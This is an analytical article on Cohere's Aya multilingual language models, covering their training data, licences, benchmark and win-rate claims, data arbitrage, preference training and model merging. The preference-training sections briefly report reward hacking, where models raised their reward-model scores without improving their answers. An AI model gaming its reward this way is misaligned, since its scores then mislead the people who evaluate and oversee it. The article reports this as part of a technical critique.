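# Cohere's later Aya models: Aya 23, Aya Expanse and Aya Vision

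## The Aya series and the terms on which the models are released

Aya is a series of multilingual language models from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. The first model, Aya 101, came out in February 2024 and follows instructions in 101 languages. Three later families cover 23 languages each: Aya 23 (May 2024), Aya Expanse (October 2024) and Aya Vision (March 2025), which accepts images as well as text. All of the models have open weights, so anyone who agrees to Cohere's conditions can download their parameters, the numbers set during training. For the three later families, those conditions prohibit commercial use.

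Cohere Labs traces its history to "for.ai", a volunteer research group from 2017. Two of the group's founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. In June 2022 the company revived the name for a research lab and community called Cohere For AI, which it renamed Cohere Labs in April 2025. Cohere's *Aya Vision* (2025), which announced the last of the three model families, is dated 4 March, so all three families first appeared under the name Cohere For AI.

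### Aya 101 and its dataset

Developers usually make a chat model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text and may well follow a question with more questions. In the second, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the base model further on example prompts paired with good answers. Cohere's papers call this instruction fine-tuning. Such examples are scarce outside English. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, cite an estimate that 73% of popular datasets of this kind are mainly English.

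Volunteers in the lab's community began work on the gap in January 2023, according to Cohere For AI's slide deck *The Aya Movement at a glance*. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) describe the web tool they built for this work in *Aya Dataset*. They report that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered to write prompts and answers in their own languages, correct existing ones and rate each other's work. (The paper on the model gives 110 countries.) The volunteers produced 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages. Participation was uneven, with 58.8% of contributions coming from Asia and 27.4% from Africa, and a few countries had only one registered user.

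Handwritten examples are slow to collect, so the project also used two faster methods. Fluent speakers wrote templates that turn records in existing datasets into prompts and answers, and the project machine-translated English datasets into 101 languages. The resulting Aya Collection holds 513 million examples in 114 languages. People wrote or corrected about one in 2,500 of them by hand.

Üstün and colleagues made Aya 101 by fine-tuning mT5, a 13-billion-parameter base model that Google researchers had described in 2020. They used a mixture of 203 million examples, 21.5% of them in English. Most of the mixture, 168 million examples, was xP3x, a set of academic datasets recast as instructions. The handwritten pairs came to 199,500. Another 6.8 million were synthetic examples from Cohere's Command model, which the team translated into 93 languages. Üstün and colleagues classify 51 of the 101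 languages as lower-resourced, meaning that researchers have little recorded or annotated text in them.

### The curse of multilinguality, and how to read a win rate

The curse of multilinguality is the drop in quality per language when a model of fixed size must serve more languages, since all of them share the same parameters. Dividing parameters by languages gives about 0.13 billion per language for Aya 101 and 1.5 billion for the larger Aya 23 model. This ratio is only a rough indication of the pressure, because models don't divide their parameters this way and related languages can help one another. That pressure is why the Aya series moved from 101 languages to 23, a change that Maginative's *Aya 23 is a New State-of-the-Art, Multilingual, Open Weights Model from Cohere* describes as one from breadth to depth.

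Whether the trade paid off is a question about comparisons, and Cohere makes many of its comparisons with win rates. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer to each, and a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers it. Ties go in a separate column. The judge can be a person: in seven languages, human annotators gave Aya 101 a win rate of 75% over mT0x, another fine-tuned version of mT5 for the same 101 languages. (The slide deck has 77%.)

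More often, a language model, called an LLM judge, chooses in place of a person. Cohere Labs used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge Aya Expanse and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge Aya Vision's answers to image questions. A program can mark an academic benchmark without a judge because the questions have fixed correct answers, such as multiple-choice options.

Ties make win rates easy to misread. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), a study of further training for the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, includes an English comparison with 53.0% wins, 7.5% ties and 39.5% losses. On 200 prompts, that would be 106 wins, 15 ties and 79 losses. The model led by 13.5 points, rather than the 6 points a 53% win rate would imply without ties, and it won 57% of the 185 prompts that had a winner. With only 200 prompts, the sampling error on that lead would be about 13 points either way, so the lead is only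 just distinguishable from zero.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. Cohere Labs compared Aya Expanse 32B with Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5, so the published win rates show how it ranked against the models of 2024. The makers of all four have since released newer models.

### The releases

In the table, context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Command is the family of models that Cohere sells to businesses. The larger Aya Vision model starts from Aya Expanse 32B and the smaller from Command R7B, according to *Equally Fluent in Many Languages*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

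| Family | Release | Parameters | Starting model | Languages | Context length | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 13 February 2024 | 13 billion | mT5 | 101 | Not given on the model card | Apache 2.0 |
| Aya 23 | May 2024 | 8 and 35 billion | Command family | 23 | 8,192 | CC-BY-NC and use policy |
| Aya Expanse | October 2024 | 8 and 32 billion | Command family | 23 | 8,000 (8B); 128,000 (32B) | CC-BY-NC and use policy |
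| Aya Vision | 4 March 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | Command R7B (8B); Aya Expanse 32B (32B) | 23 | 16,000 | CC-BY-NC and use policy |

### What the licence allows

Üstün and colleagues released Aya 101 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence under which anyone may use, change and sell the work. They chose training datasets partly because their licences were compatible with such a release. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted at the time that the training data had the same licence as the model.

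From Aya 23 onwards, the terms are much more restrictive. The licence is CC-BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that lets people use, modify and share a work for non-commercial purposes if they credit its maker. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya-23-35B* adds an acceptable use policy, as do the cards for the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse and Aya Vision. To access the files on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, users must also log in, accept the licence and agree to share their contact details. They then receive emails about Cohere's research, events and products until they unsubscribe. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* has no such access form.

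In the use policy, Cohere Labs forbids six kinds of use, for the models and for anything derived from them. Most are familiar from other AI companies' rules:

- violence, threats, hate speech and the promotion of self-harm
- harassment and abuse
- sexual exploitation, above all of children
- collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without lawful authority or consent
- fraud and deception, including spam, fake reviews, deepfakes and passing off the model's text as a person's
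- making synthetic data for commercial purposes, for instance to train, improve or benchmark a derived model

The last of these applies even if Aya itself is not part of the finished product. A start-up could not, for example, have Aya Expanse write ten thousand customer-service dialogues in Turkish and then train its own chatbot on them. This also complicates VentureBeat's 2025 advice to businesses, which said that the licence would keep Aya Vision out of paid apps but that they could still use it for internal research, prototyping and benchmarking. Some of those uses are probably allowed, but prototyping with a product in view looks much closer to what the licence forbids, and a company would want Cohere's answer in writing.

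These terms fall outside the usual meaning of "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that restrict fields of use, and it gives business as an example of a field that must be left open. The CC-BY-NC licence fails that test, and the use policy would also fail it on its own.

Cohere Labs explains the releases as a service to research. In the model cards, it says it hopes that publishing the weights will make community research more accessible worldwide. In the use policy, it describes independent research as necessary for sharing the benefits of generative AI fairly and for assessing its risks. These aims don't explain why commercial use is excluded, and the cards give no reason for it. A possible reason is that the later families were built from Command, which Cohere sells, whereas Aya 101 was built from a model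 that Google had already given away. A permissive licence on Aya Expanse would give competitors a model closely related to Cohere's own product.

Critics object that "open" implies more than such a licence grants. In March 2025, Willison (2025) called Command A, a Cohere model released on the same terms, "open weights but very much not open source". That description fits the later Aya models equally well. Cohere Labs can fairly reply that its model cards accurately describe the release as "open weights". The lab's home page calls Aya "open source" in an entry about the 101-language model, where the term is correct, but a reader could easily assume it also applies to the later models. VentureBeat's article praises Aya Vision's "open-source nature" despite having set out the non-commercial terms earlier.

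### What outsiders can check

Cohere Labs has released data as well as weights. The Aya Dataset, the Aya Collection and the Aya Evaluation Suite are all public under Apache 2.0. The suite's test prompts include 250 that people wrote from scratch in each of seven languages and 200 that the team translated into 101 languages. The lab has also released the prompts it used in later comparisons, m-ArenaHard for text and AyaVisionBench for images.

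With these, an outsider can run a model on the same prompts, read the answers, and use a different judge or compare the model with a newer one. For example, *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, chose Aya Expanse 32B over Google's Gemma 3 27B for its experiments, partly because Aya Expanse performed better on more language pairs. Researchers can also fine-tune the models for non-commercial purposes. Repeating Cohere's judgments exactly is harder, since it requires access to the particular versions of GPT-4o and Claude that Cohere used as judges.

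Most of what went into making the models is unpublished. Cohere has not released the training data for the Command base models or the internal reward model (a model that scores answers numerically for quality) that it used in making Aya Expanse. Cohere's documentation page *Aya Expanse* offers the instruction data "used for development of these models" for download, but *Hearing to Translate* lists the size of the training data as undisclosed. Both can be true if the download is only part of the training data. For Aya Vision, *Equally Fluent in Many Languages* lists the training datasets and the design of the adapter, the part that connects image to text, as undisclosed.

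Outside researchers therefore cannot search the pre-training data for test questions the model might have seen in advance. They also cannot rebuild Aya Expanse with one ingredient missing to find out how much of its quality came from the lab's multilingual methods and how much from the strength of the underlying Command model. Aya 101 is easier to examine on both counts because its base model is public and its card names every dataset used in fine-tuning.

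### Availability in late 2026

Hugging Face still hosted the models in August 2026 and counted about 12,000 downloads of Aya Expanse 32B in the preceding month. Cohere has narrowed access through its programming interface (API), which lets customers query models on the company's servers. At the start of December 2026, it listed the 32-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse and Aya Vision as live, along with the newer Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model for 70 languages. It did not list Aya 23 or Aya 101.

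Cohere removed the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya Expanse and Aya Vision from its interface on 4 April 2026. In *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026), Cohere warned that requests to them would fail and recommended Command models instead. A university group with a downloaded copy can keep using it for research, but the licence on the weights does not let a business that relied on the interface run the same model commercially on its own machines.

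## Aya 23: fewer languages on a stronger base model

*Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) presents the first of the 23-language model families as an experiment in depth versus breadth, testing how far covering fewer languages would ease the curse of multilinguality.

### Why these 23 languages

The team had built Aya 101 on mT5 because few other base models had been trained on text in 101 languages. By 2024 mT5 performed much worse than newer models, and its training data didn't cover recent events. For Aya 23 the team switched to Cohere's own Command series and chose the 23 languages in the pre-training data of one of those models, Command R. Earlier research had found it hard to add a language after that first stage of training.

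Thirteen of the languages are European: Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The other ten are Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The Aya 23 paper estimates that these languages cover about half of the world's population. None is native to sub-Saharan Africa, and the paper acknowledges that the list underrepresents both Africa and Asia.

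### The models and their training data

The 35-billion-parameter model (35B) is a further fine-tuned version of Command R, and the 8-billion one (8B) starts from a smaller model in the same series. Both have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A vocabulary drawn mostly from English splits words in other scripts into many short pieces, which makes text in those languages slower and more expensive to process. To avoid this, Cohere built the vocabulary from a sample of text balanced across languages. Such a large vocabulary adds to the models' size, and the numbers that represent it make up about 13% of the 8B model's parameters.

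The fine-tuning examples came from four sources:

- **Templates:** 55.7 million examples, made by recasting 161 existing datasets as prompts and answers.
- **People:** 55,000 pairs, the part of the Aya Dataset that is in the 23 languages.
- **Translation:** 1.1 million examples from English datasets, with at most 3,000 per language from any one dataset.
- **A stronger model:** 1.63 million answers that Cohere's Command R+ wrote to translated prompts.

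People wrote roughly one in a thousand of these examples. The counts describe the whole pool, but training used only about 10.5 million examples, and the paper doesn't give each source's share of them.

The main change in method is that Command R+ wrote its answers directly in each of the 23 languages, whereas for Aya 101, Üstün and colleagues had translated synthetic examples into other languages. Translation errors could therefore enter only through the prompts. Cohere's terms of use forbid training other models on its models' output. Aryabumi and colleagues note that they received a special exception, and an outside group would need the same permission to repeat this step.

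Aya 23's training ended with supervised fine-tuning, whereas Google and Mistral had also trained two rival models, Gemma and Mixtral, on preferences between answers. The team trained Aya 23 to answer single prompts and did not optimise it for longer conversations.

### Benchmark results

The table gives the main scores. Multilingual MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, translated from English by ChatGPT. The maths test has 250 school word problems, translated by people. The translation and summary scores measure how closely a model's text matches a reference text. Higher scores are better throughout.

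| Model | Parameters | MMLU, 14 languages (%) | Maths, 7 languages (%) | Translation into English | Translation from English | Summaries, 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 13 billion | 41.1 | 8.1 | 35.9 | 30.4 | 27.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 44.6 | 27.9 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 7 billion | 47.6 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 8 billion | 48.2 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
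| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion (12.9 billion active per token) | 57.1 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Aya 23 35B | 35 billion | 58.2 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 37.8 | 30.9 |

Aya 23 improves on Aya 101 on everything except summarisation, where the 8B model only ties. Its leads over the other companies' models are much narrower on MMLU and maths. Aryabumi and colleagues write that the 8B model has the best MMLU score of the smaller models in 11 of the 14 languages, but it is first in nine by their own figures. Gemma is ahead in Spanish, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Chinese, each by less than a point. With about 13,000 questions per language, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The two models are roughly level, apart from clearer Aya leads in Arabic (4.3 points) and Romanian (2.5).

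The 35B model trails Mixtral in nine of the 14 languages, all of them European, by up to 3.6 points. It leads in the other five, by 12.1 points in Arabic, 10.0 in Hindi, 6.5 in Vietnamese, 3.5 in Indonesian and 2.8 in Chinese, so its average lead of 1.1 points depends heavily on which languages the test includes. The paper's introduction wrongly says that the 35B model has the highest results across all tasks and languages. In maths, the 35B model also trails Mixtral in Japanese, and the 8B model trails Gemma in French and Russian.

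The gaps are widest in translation and summarisation, but Aya 23 had an advantage in both because its training data included other examples of these tasks. Mistral and Mixtral also tended to reply in English when the text was in another language, which ruins a summary score. Such a reply fails someone who wanted a summary in Turkish, but the resulting low score is weak evidence of how well the model summarises.

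### Fewer languages or a better base model?

None of these results isolates the effect of covering fewer languages, because the team also changed the base model and the fine-tuning data between Aya 101 and Aya 23. A proper test would require training the same base model twice on the same amount of text, once with 23 languages and once with 101, and then fine-tuning both in the same way. That would be expensive, and Aryabumi and colleagues didn't attempt it. They credit the narrower focus with large gains in their introduction, but credit the stronger base model when they discuss the maths results and the preference ratings.

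Comparing Aya 23 with Gemma gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement over Aya 101 could come from a newer base model. Google trained Gemma mainly on English and made no explicit claim that it supported other languages, yet it beat Aya 101 by 6.5 points on MMLU and 25.9 points in maths. Aya 23 8B beat Aya 101 by 7.1 and 28.5 points, so a newer base model could account for most of the improvement on these two tests. In translation, however, Gemma scored below Aya 101, while Aya 23 8B scored above both. Multilingual training clearly helped with translation, but the figures can't show whether the gain came from the pre-training text, the fine-tuning examples or the shorter list of languages.

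The stronger reading has still spread. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) states as background that the Aya team realised extra languages were hurting the model. Earlier work on the curse of multilinguality gave the team good reason to suspect this, but the comparison with Aya 101 doesn't establish it.

In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) at the same lab ran a better-controlled test of the effect of adding languages, at a later stage of training. They trained 16 models from one base to write out their reasoning in the language of the prompt. Ten models were trained on English and one other language, five on English and two others, and one on English and ten others. Accuracy barely changed as the number of languages grew. Models trained on more languages were also more likely to reason in the user's language when they had seen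 no reasoning examples in it. However, the base model already covered about 70 languages, and each extra language added at most 5,000 examples. The experiment suggests that adding languages reduces accuracy little, if at all, in this kind of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show the effect in pre-training.

### GPT-4 and human raters disagree

Aryabumi and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 judged them in ten languages and preferred Aya 23 8B to Aya 101 on 82.4% of prompts, with 14.3% going the other way. Paid professional annotators, who rated answers in five languages, gave the 8B model a win rate of only 50.8%, against 35.6% for Aya 101. The choice of languages doesn't explain the difference, as the figures for those five show:

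| Language | GPT-4 prefers Aya 23 8B (%) | GPT-4 prefers Aya 101 (%) | People prefer Aya 23 8B (%) | People prefer Aya 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 10.5 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| French | 86.0 | 13.0 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| Hindi | 76.5 | 18.5 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Russian | 85.5 | 11.5 | 59.5 | 31.0 |
| Spanish | 87.0 | 10.5 | 52.5 | 32.0 |
| Average | 83.4 | 12.8 | 50.8 | 35.6 |

The 8B model led by about 71 points on average with GPT-4 as the judge, and by 15 points with human judges. In English, the human judges rated the two models equal.

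The Aya 23 paper attributes this to the annotators having seen unfinished versions. Because human rating takes time and money, it was done on intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and the paper predicts that the final models would have done better. That is plausible, but the improvement would have to be very large. In English, it would mean going from a tie to winning eight prompts in ten. The prediction also rests partly on GPT-4's ratings, which are themselves in doubt. GPT-4 ratings of the same unfinished checkpoints would have helped to settle the matter, but the paper reports none.

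People may have seen smaller differences on these prompts than GPT-4 did. They preferred the unfinished 35B model to the unfinished 8B one by only 41.7% to 37.1%, although the finished models are ten points apart on MMLU. If they did see smaller differences, GPT-4's comparisons with outside models need the same caution. It gave the 8B model average win rates of 65.0% over Gemma and 65.2% over Mistral, and the 35B model 60.9% over Mixtral. The published human ratings compare the Aya models only with one another. Even GPT-4 preferred Mistral to the 8B model in English, and Mixtral to the 35B model in English, French and Spanish.

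### Harmful answers and toxicity

To test safety, the team gave each model 120 adversarial prompts in six languages, covering harms such as crime, physical injury and misinformation. GPT-4 classified 84.0% of Aya 101's answers as harmful, compared with 51.9% for Aya 23 8B and 26.2% for Aya 23 35B. Aryabumi and colleagues describe the average reduction as at least half, which is true of the 35B model (69%) but not of the 8B model (38%), whose rate fell by less than half in all six languages.

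Neither model had any targeted safety training. They learned about refusing only from examples that happened to be among Command R+'s answers, so the improvement was largely a by-product. The Aya 23 paper treats the scores as a measure of how much safety work remained. A model that gives harmful answers to half of such requests would need more of that work before being offered to the public.

The toxicity results are mixed. The team asked the models to complete sentences about people of different genders, ethnicities and religions, took 25 completions of each, and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. Aya 23 produced less toxic text than Aya 101 in German, French, Dutch, Portuguese and Chinese, but slightly more in English. Its English descriptions of Asian and Latin American people were less toxic than Aya 101's, but those of Black and white people were much more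 likely to be toxic, especially descriptions of women.

### Tiny Aya and the return to breadth

Cohere Labs went back to a longer list of languages in 2026 with Tiny Aya, which covers 70. The model has only about 0.05 billion parameters per language, less than half of Aya 101's figure and a seventh of Aya 23 8B's. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) trained a new base model from scratch, so they could choose its languages rather than accept those of an existing model.

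The team sorted 67 languages into five regions: Europe (31), Asia-Pacific (12), Africa (10), South Asia (9) and West Asia (5). One version, Global, is meant to be balanced across all of them. Of the three regional versions, Earth specialises in African and West Asian languages, Fire in South Asian ones, and Water in European and Asia-Pacific ones. Regional training can make a model less safe and less consistent at following instructions, so the team merged each regional model's weights with Global's. The licence is again non-commercial with a use policy, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base*.

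Salamanca and colleagues compared Global with five other open-weight models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Global had the best average in translation, and beat Google's Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages on one test. It came fifth of the six on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, scoring 44.9% on a multilingual MMLU against 54.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. In maths, it scored 52.8% across 35 languages against Qwen's 62.5%, but it scored higher on the African languages among them, with 39.2% against 20.9%. Specialisation helped most in translation from English, particularly into South Asian languages.

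The maths score is also close to the 53.7% that Aya 23 35B, which has about ten times as many parameters, achieved in seven languages. The two tests used different prompts and partly different translations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better training can outweigh the effect of covering more languages.

The team stopped using win rates to evaluate Tiny Aya. Early in development, the model won more than 90% of comparisons with Gemma 3 4B in Welsh because it could produce Welsh at all, regardless of quality. The team had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency. On a set of everyday prompts in 66 languages, Global averaged 86.9 out of 100 and Qwen3.5-4B averaged 81.1. Global's scores also varied far less between languages, with a standard deviation of 6.2 compared with 18.3 for Qwen3.5-4B.

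That evenness did not appear in an outside test of grammar. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models in 101 languages on pairs of sentences that were identical except for one agreement error, checking whether each model assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Tiny Aya's base model was right 97.6% of the time in the languages with the most web text and 62.1% in those with the least. Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages" despite its makers' claims.

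The criticism is fair but limited, and other models show a similar decline. Scores for the other five model families, tested in versions with 8 to 35 billion parameters, fell by 30 to 34 points between the same two groups, compared with 35.5 for Tiny Aya. The lowest group also includes languages such as Gothic and Abkhaz that Tiny Aya was never meant to cover, and agreement is only a small part of grammar. Still, Cohere Labs acknowledges in the model card that quality is more consistent in high-resource languages and may vary more in the least-resourced ones.

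## Aya Expanse: choosing among teachers, preference training and merging

Cohere released Aya Expanse on 24 October 2024, five months after Aya 23. SiliconANGLE's *Cohere announces Aya Expanse multilingual AI model family for researchers* (2024) reported the lab's claim that the models outperformed the leading open rivals. The team had changed most of the post-training process. Aya 23 used only supervised fine-tuning, and its synthetic answers came from a single model. For Aya Expanse, the team picked the best of several models' answers, trained on preferences between answers, and averaged the weights of separately trained models.

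### Data arbitrage

A teacher model writes answers on which a student model then trains. With 23 languages, it is hard to find one teacher that is good at all of them. Data arbitrage avoids the choice by sending each prompt to several teachers and keeping the answer that a reward model scores highest. For a prompt $p$ and teachers $T_1, \dots, T_M$, the training set receives

$$c^*(p) = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, \{T_1(p), \dots, T_M(p)\}} r(p, c)$$

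where $r(p, c)$ is the reward model's score for answer $c$, and "arg max" picks out the answer with the highest score.

Suppose three teachers answer a Turkish prompt and the reward model scores their answers 0.62, 0.81 and 0.35. The second teacher's answer goes into the training set. If the scores on an Arabic prompt were 0.74, 0.58 and 0.49, the first teacher's answer would be used. Nobody has to know beforehand which teacher is good at Turkish, but every teacher has to answer every prompt.

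*Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with nine teachers of roughly 8 billion parameters. Three were general models (Aya 23, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2), four specialised in groups of languages, and two in a single language each (Chinese and Turkish). The student, Aya 23 8B, was trained on answers to 10,000 prompts in each of seven languages. GPT-4 then compared the resulting students' answers to 200 open-ended prompts per language.

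Arbitrage beat training on a single teacher by 56.5% on average, and training on the best single teacher by 28.1%. (The abstract wrongly attaches the 56.5% to the best teacher.) These percentages appear to be the ratio of wins to losses, minus one, and are not differences in win rate. For instance, the "119.5%" improvement over a student whose teachers were picked at random went with a lead of 30.6 points, or about 56 wins and 26 losses per 100 prompts. On the same reading, the arbitrage student won about 128 times for every 100 losses to the student of the best single teacher, which is a solid gain but smaller than the percentages suggest at first sight.

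The reward model's choices would have been hard to predict. Of the answers it chose, 60% of the English ones came from Llama 3 and 53% of the Arabic ones from Aya 23, but only 0.6% of the Turkish ones came from the Turkish specialist.

LLM judges can favour long answers, and the arbitrage student wrote about 14% more than the students of single teachers. But length probably doesn't explain the result, because a student trained with another version of the method wrote far longer answers and had a smaller advantage over single teachers. For that version, Odumakinde and colleagues trained a small model to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone, which avoids generating nine answers. Arbitrage made little difference on three multiple-choice tests, averaging 59.5% against 59.0% for single teachers. The team did not test safety.

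### Preference training

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference training shows a model a worse answer to each prompt as well as a good one. Aya Expanse uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

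- $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the better answer and $y_-$ the worse one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41 (with $\beta = 0.5$). The loss depends only on the change relative to the frozen copy, so a preference the model already had does not lower it.

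The first pairs came from the arbitrage stage. The team used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as $y_+$ and the lowest-scoring as $y_-$, so the Turkish prompt above would pair the answers that scored 0.81 and 0.35. In each of three more rounds, the current model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained on the best and worst. Cohere stopped after three because further rounds brought small gains and sometimes reward hacking, where a model's scores rise without its answers improving.

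Earlier work at the lab explains why the later rounds used the model's own answers. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* compared two ways of training Aya 23 8B: DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. Averaged over 23 languages, the best DPO model beat the original Aya 23 8B on 50.2% of prompts and lost on 39.0%, while the best RLOO model won on 54.4% and lost on 35.8%. The repeated rounds for Aya Expanse bring new answers into DPO while keeping its simpler loss.

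The same experiments show how well preference training transfers between languages. RLOO training on English alone gave a lead of 7.3 points in the other 22 languages. When the same number of examples was spread over five languages, the lead in the remaining 18 was 19.4 points. Training on all 23 languages brought no further overall gain on open-ended prompts, but it did improve summaries.

Reward hacking may also have affected the largest RLOO run, which used 230,000 prompts and got worse after half a pass through the data. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses on certain languages and prompts.

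### Merging

Merging turns several trained models into one by arithmetic on their weights. In its simplest form, it is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of weights of model $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the model's share in the merge. If two models have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, a weight that is 0.50 in the first and 0.10 in the second becomes 0.38 in the merged model.

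For Aya Expanse, the team trained separate models on different language families but gave all of them English, Spanish and French. The models would then differ enough to be worth combining, while the shared languages helped skills transfer between them. The team merged after supervised fine-tuning and again in each round of preference training. It tried three more elaborate methods but chose weighted averaging:

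- SLERP moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight line.
- TIES drops small changes and settles conflicts where models have moved a weight in opposite directions.
- DARE-TIES discards some changes at random before applying TIES.

Cohere found that merging brought up to three times as large a gain at 32 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, asked whether merging could make a model both helpful and safe. They trained one version of Aya 23 8B on general examples and another on safety examples, and merged the two. For comparison, they trained a single model on a mixture with 15% safety examples. GPT-4 judged the answers in six languages. These are the results for models trained with DPO, all measured against the original Aya 23 8B:

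| Method | Reduction in harmful answers (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, no merging | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Weighted averaging | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES | 55.9 | 78.5 |

Weighted averaging, the method used for Aya Expanse, produced answers that the judge preferred more often than those from mixing the data, but they were less safe. The same was true for models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The abstract's gains of "up to 8% and 10%" in general performance and safety come from two different methods, each of which did worse than mixed data on the other measure. SLERP did better than mixed data on both measures.

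In another experiment, closer to the design of Aya Expanse, Aakanksha and colleagues trained six models, each on a different language, and merged them with TIES. The merged model was 6.6 points safer than a single model trained on all six languages, and its win rate was 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked even better, so adding languages caused some interference.

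None of this establishes how safe Aya Expanse is, because its team merged models that differed by language family and did so by averaging. The model card for Cohere Labs' *aya-expanse-32b* and the technical report both list "safety tuning" among the ingredients, but neither gives a safety score. This is a serious omission, since Aya 23 8B gave harmful answers to about half of the adversarial prompts in its own tests.

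### What each step added

Cohere measured the 8B model against Gemma 2 9B after each stage:

| Stage | Win rate over Gemma 2 9B (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 39.1 | – |
| Fine-tuning on arbitrage data | 48.2 | 9.1 |
| Merging | 53.3 | 5.1 |
| Preference training | 60.4 | 7.1 |

The gains add up to 21.3 points, though the figure in the report's text is 20.3. These gains don't cleanly separate the effects of the three methods. Preference training included more merging, so some of the last 7.1 points may come from merging. The first 9.1 points are measured against Aya 23, not against the same base model taught by a single teacher, so they could include the effects of anything else that changed after Aya 23.

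The maths scores give some reason to suspect that other changes mattered. Accuracy on school word problems rose from 36.5% for Aya 23 8B to 67.0% for Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere credits to the new post-training recipe. But in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, preference training slightly lowered maths scores, and the separate studies of arbitrage and merging didn't test maths. Better maths examples or a stronger base model would be a more plausible explanation.

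### How strong are the win rates?

The main comparisons use m-ArenaHard, which Cohere made by translating 500 difficult English prompts with Google Translate. The prompts came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table lists the win rates alongside scores on three academic benchmarks. Global-MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and xCOMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

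| Model | Aya Expanse's win rate against it (%) | Global-MMLU (%) | Maths (%) | Translation (xCOMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aya Expanse 8B** | – | 53.7 | 67.0 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 54.5 | 63.0 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4 | 62.6 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.7 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 71.9 |
| **Aya Expanse 32B** | – | 66.9 | 73.4 | 93.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.6 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 83.2 |
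| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.6 | 75.0 | 59.7 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.8 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 92.0 |

The 76.6% win rate in the report's abstract is against Mixtral 8x22B, which officially supports only five of the 23 languages. Against the other three large models, Aya Expanse 32B won between 51.8% and 54.0% of comparisons. Matching Llama 3.1 70B with fewer than half the parameters is impressive, but the margins are narrow.

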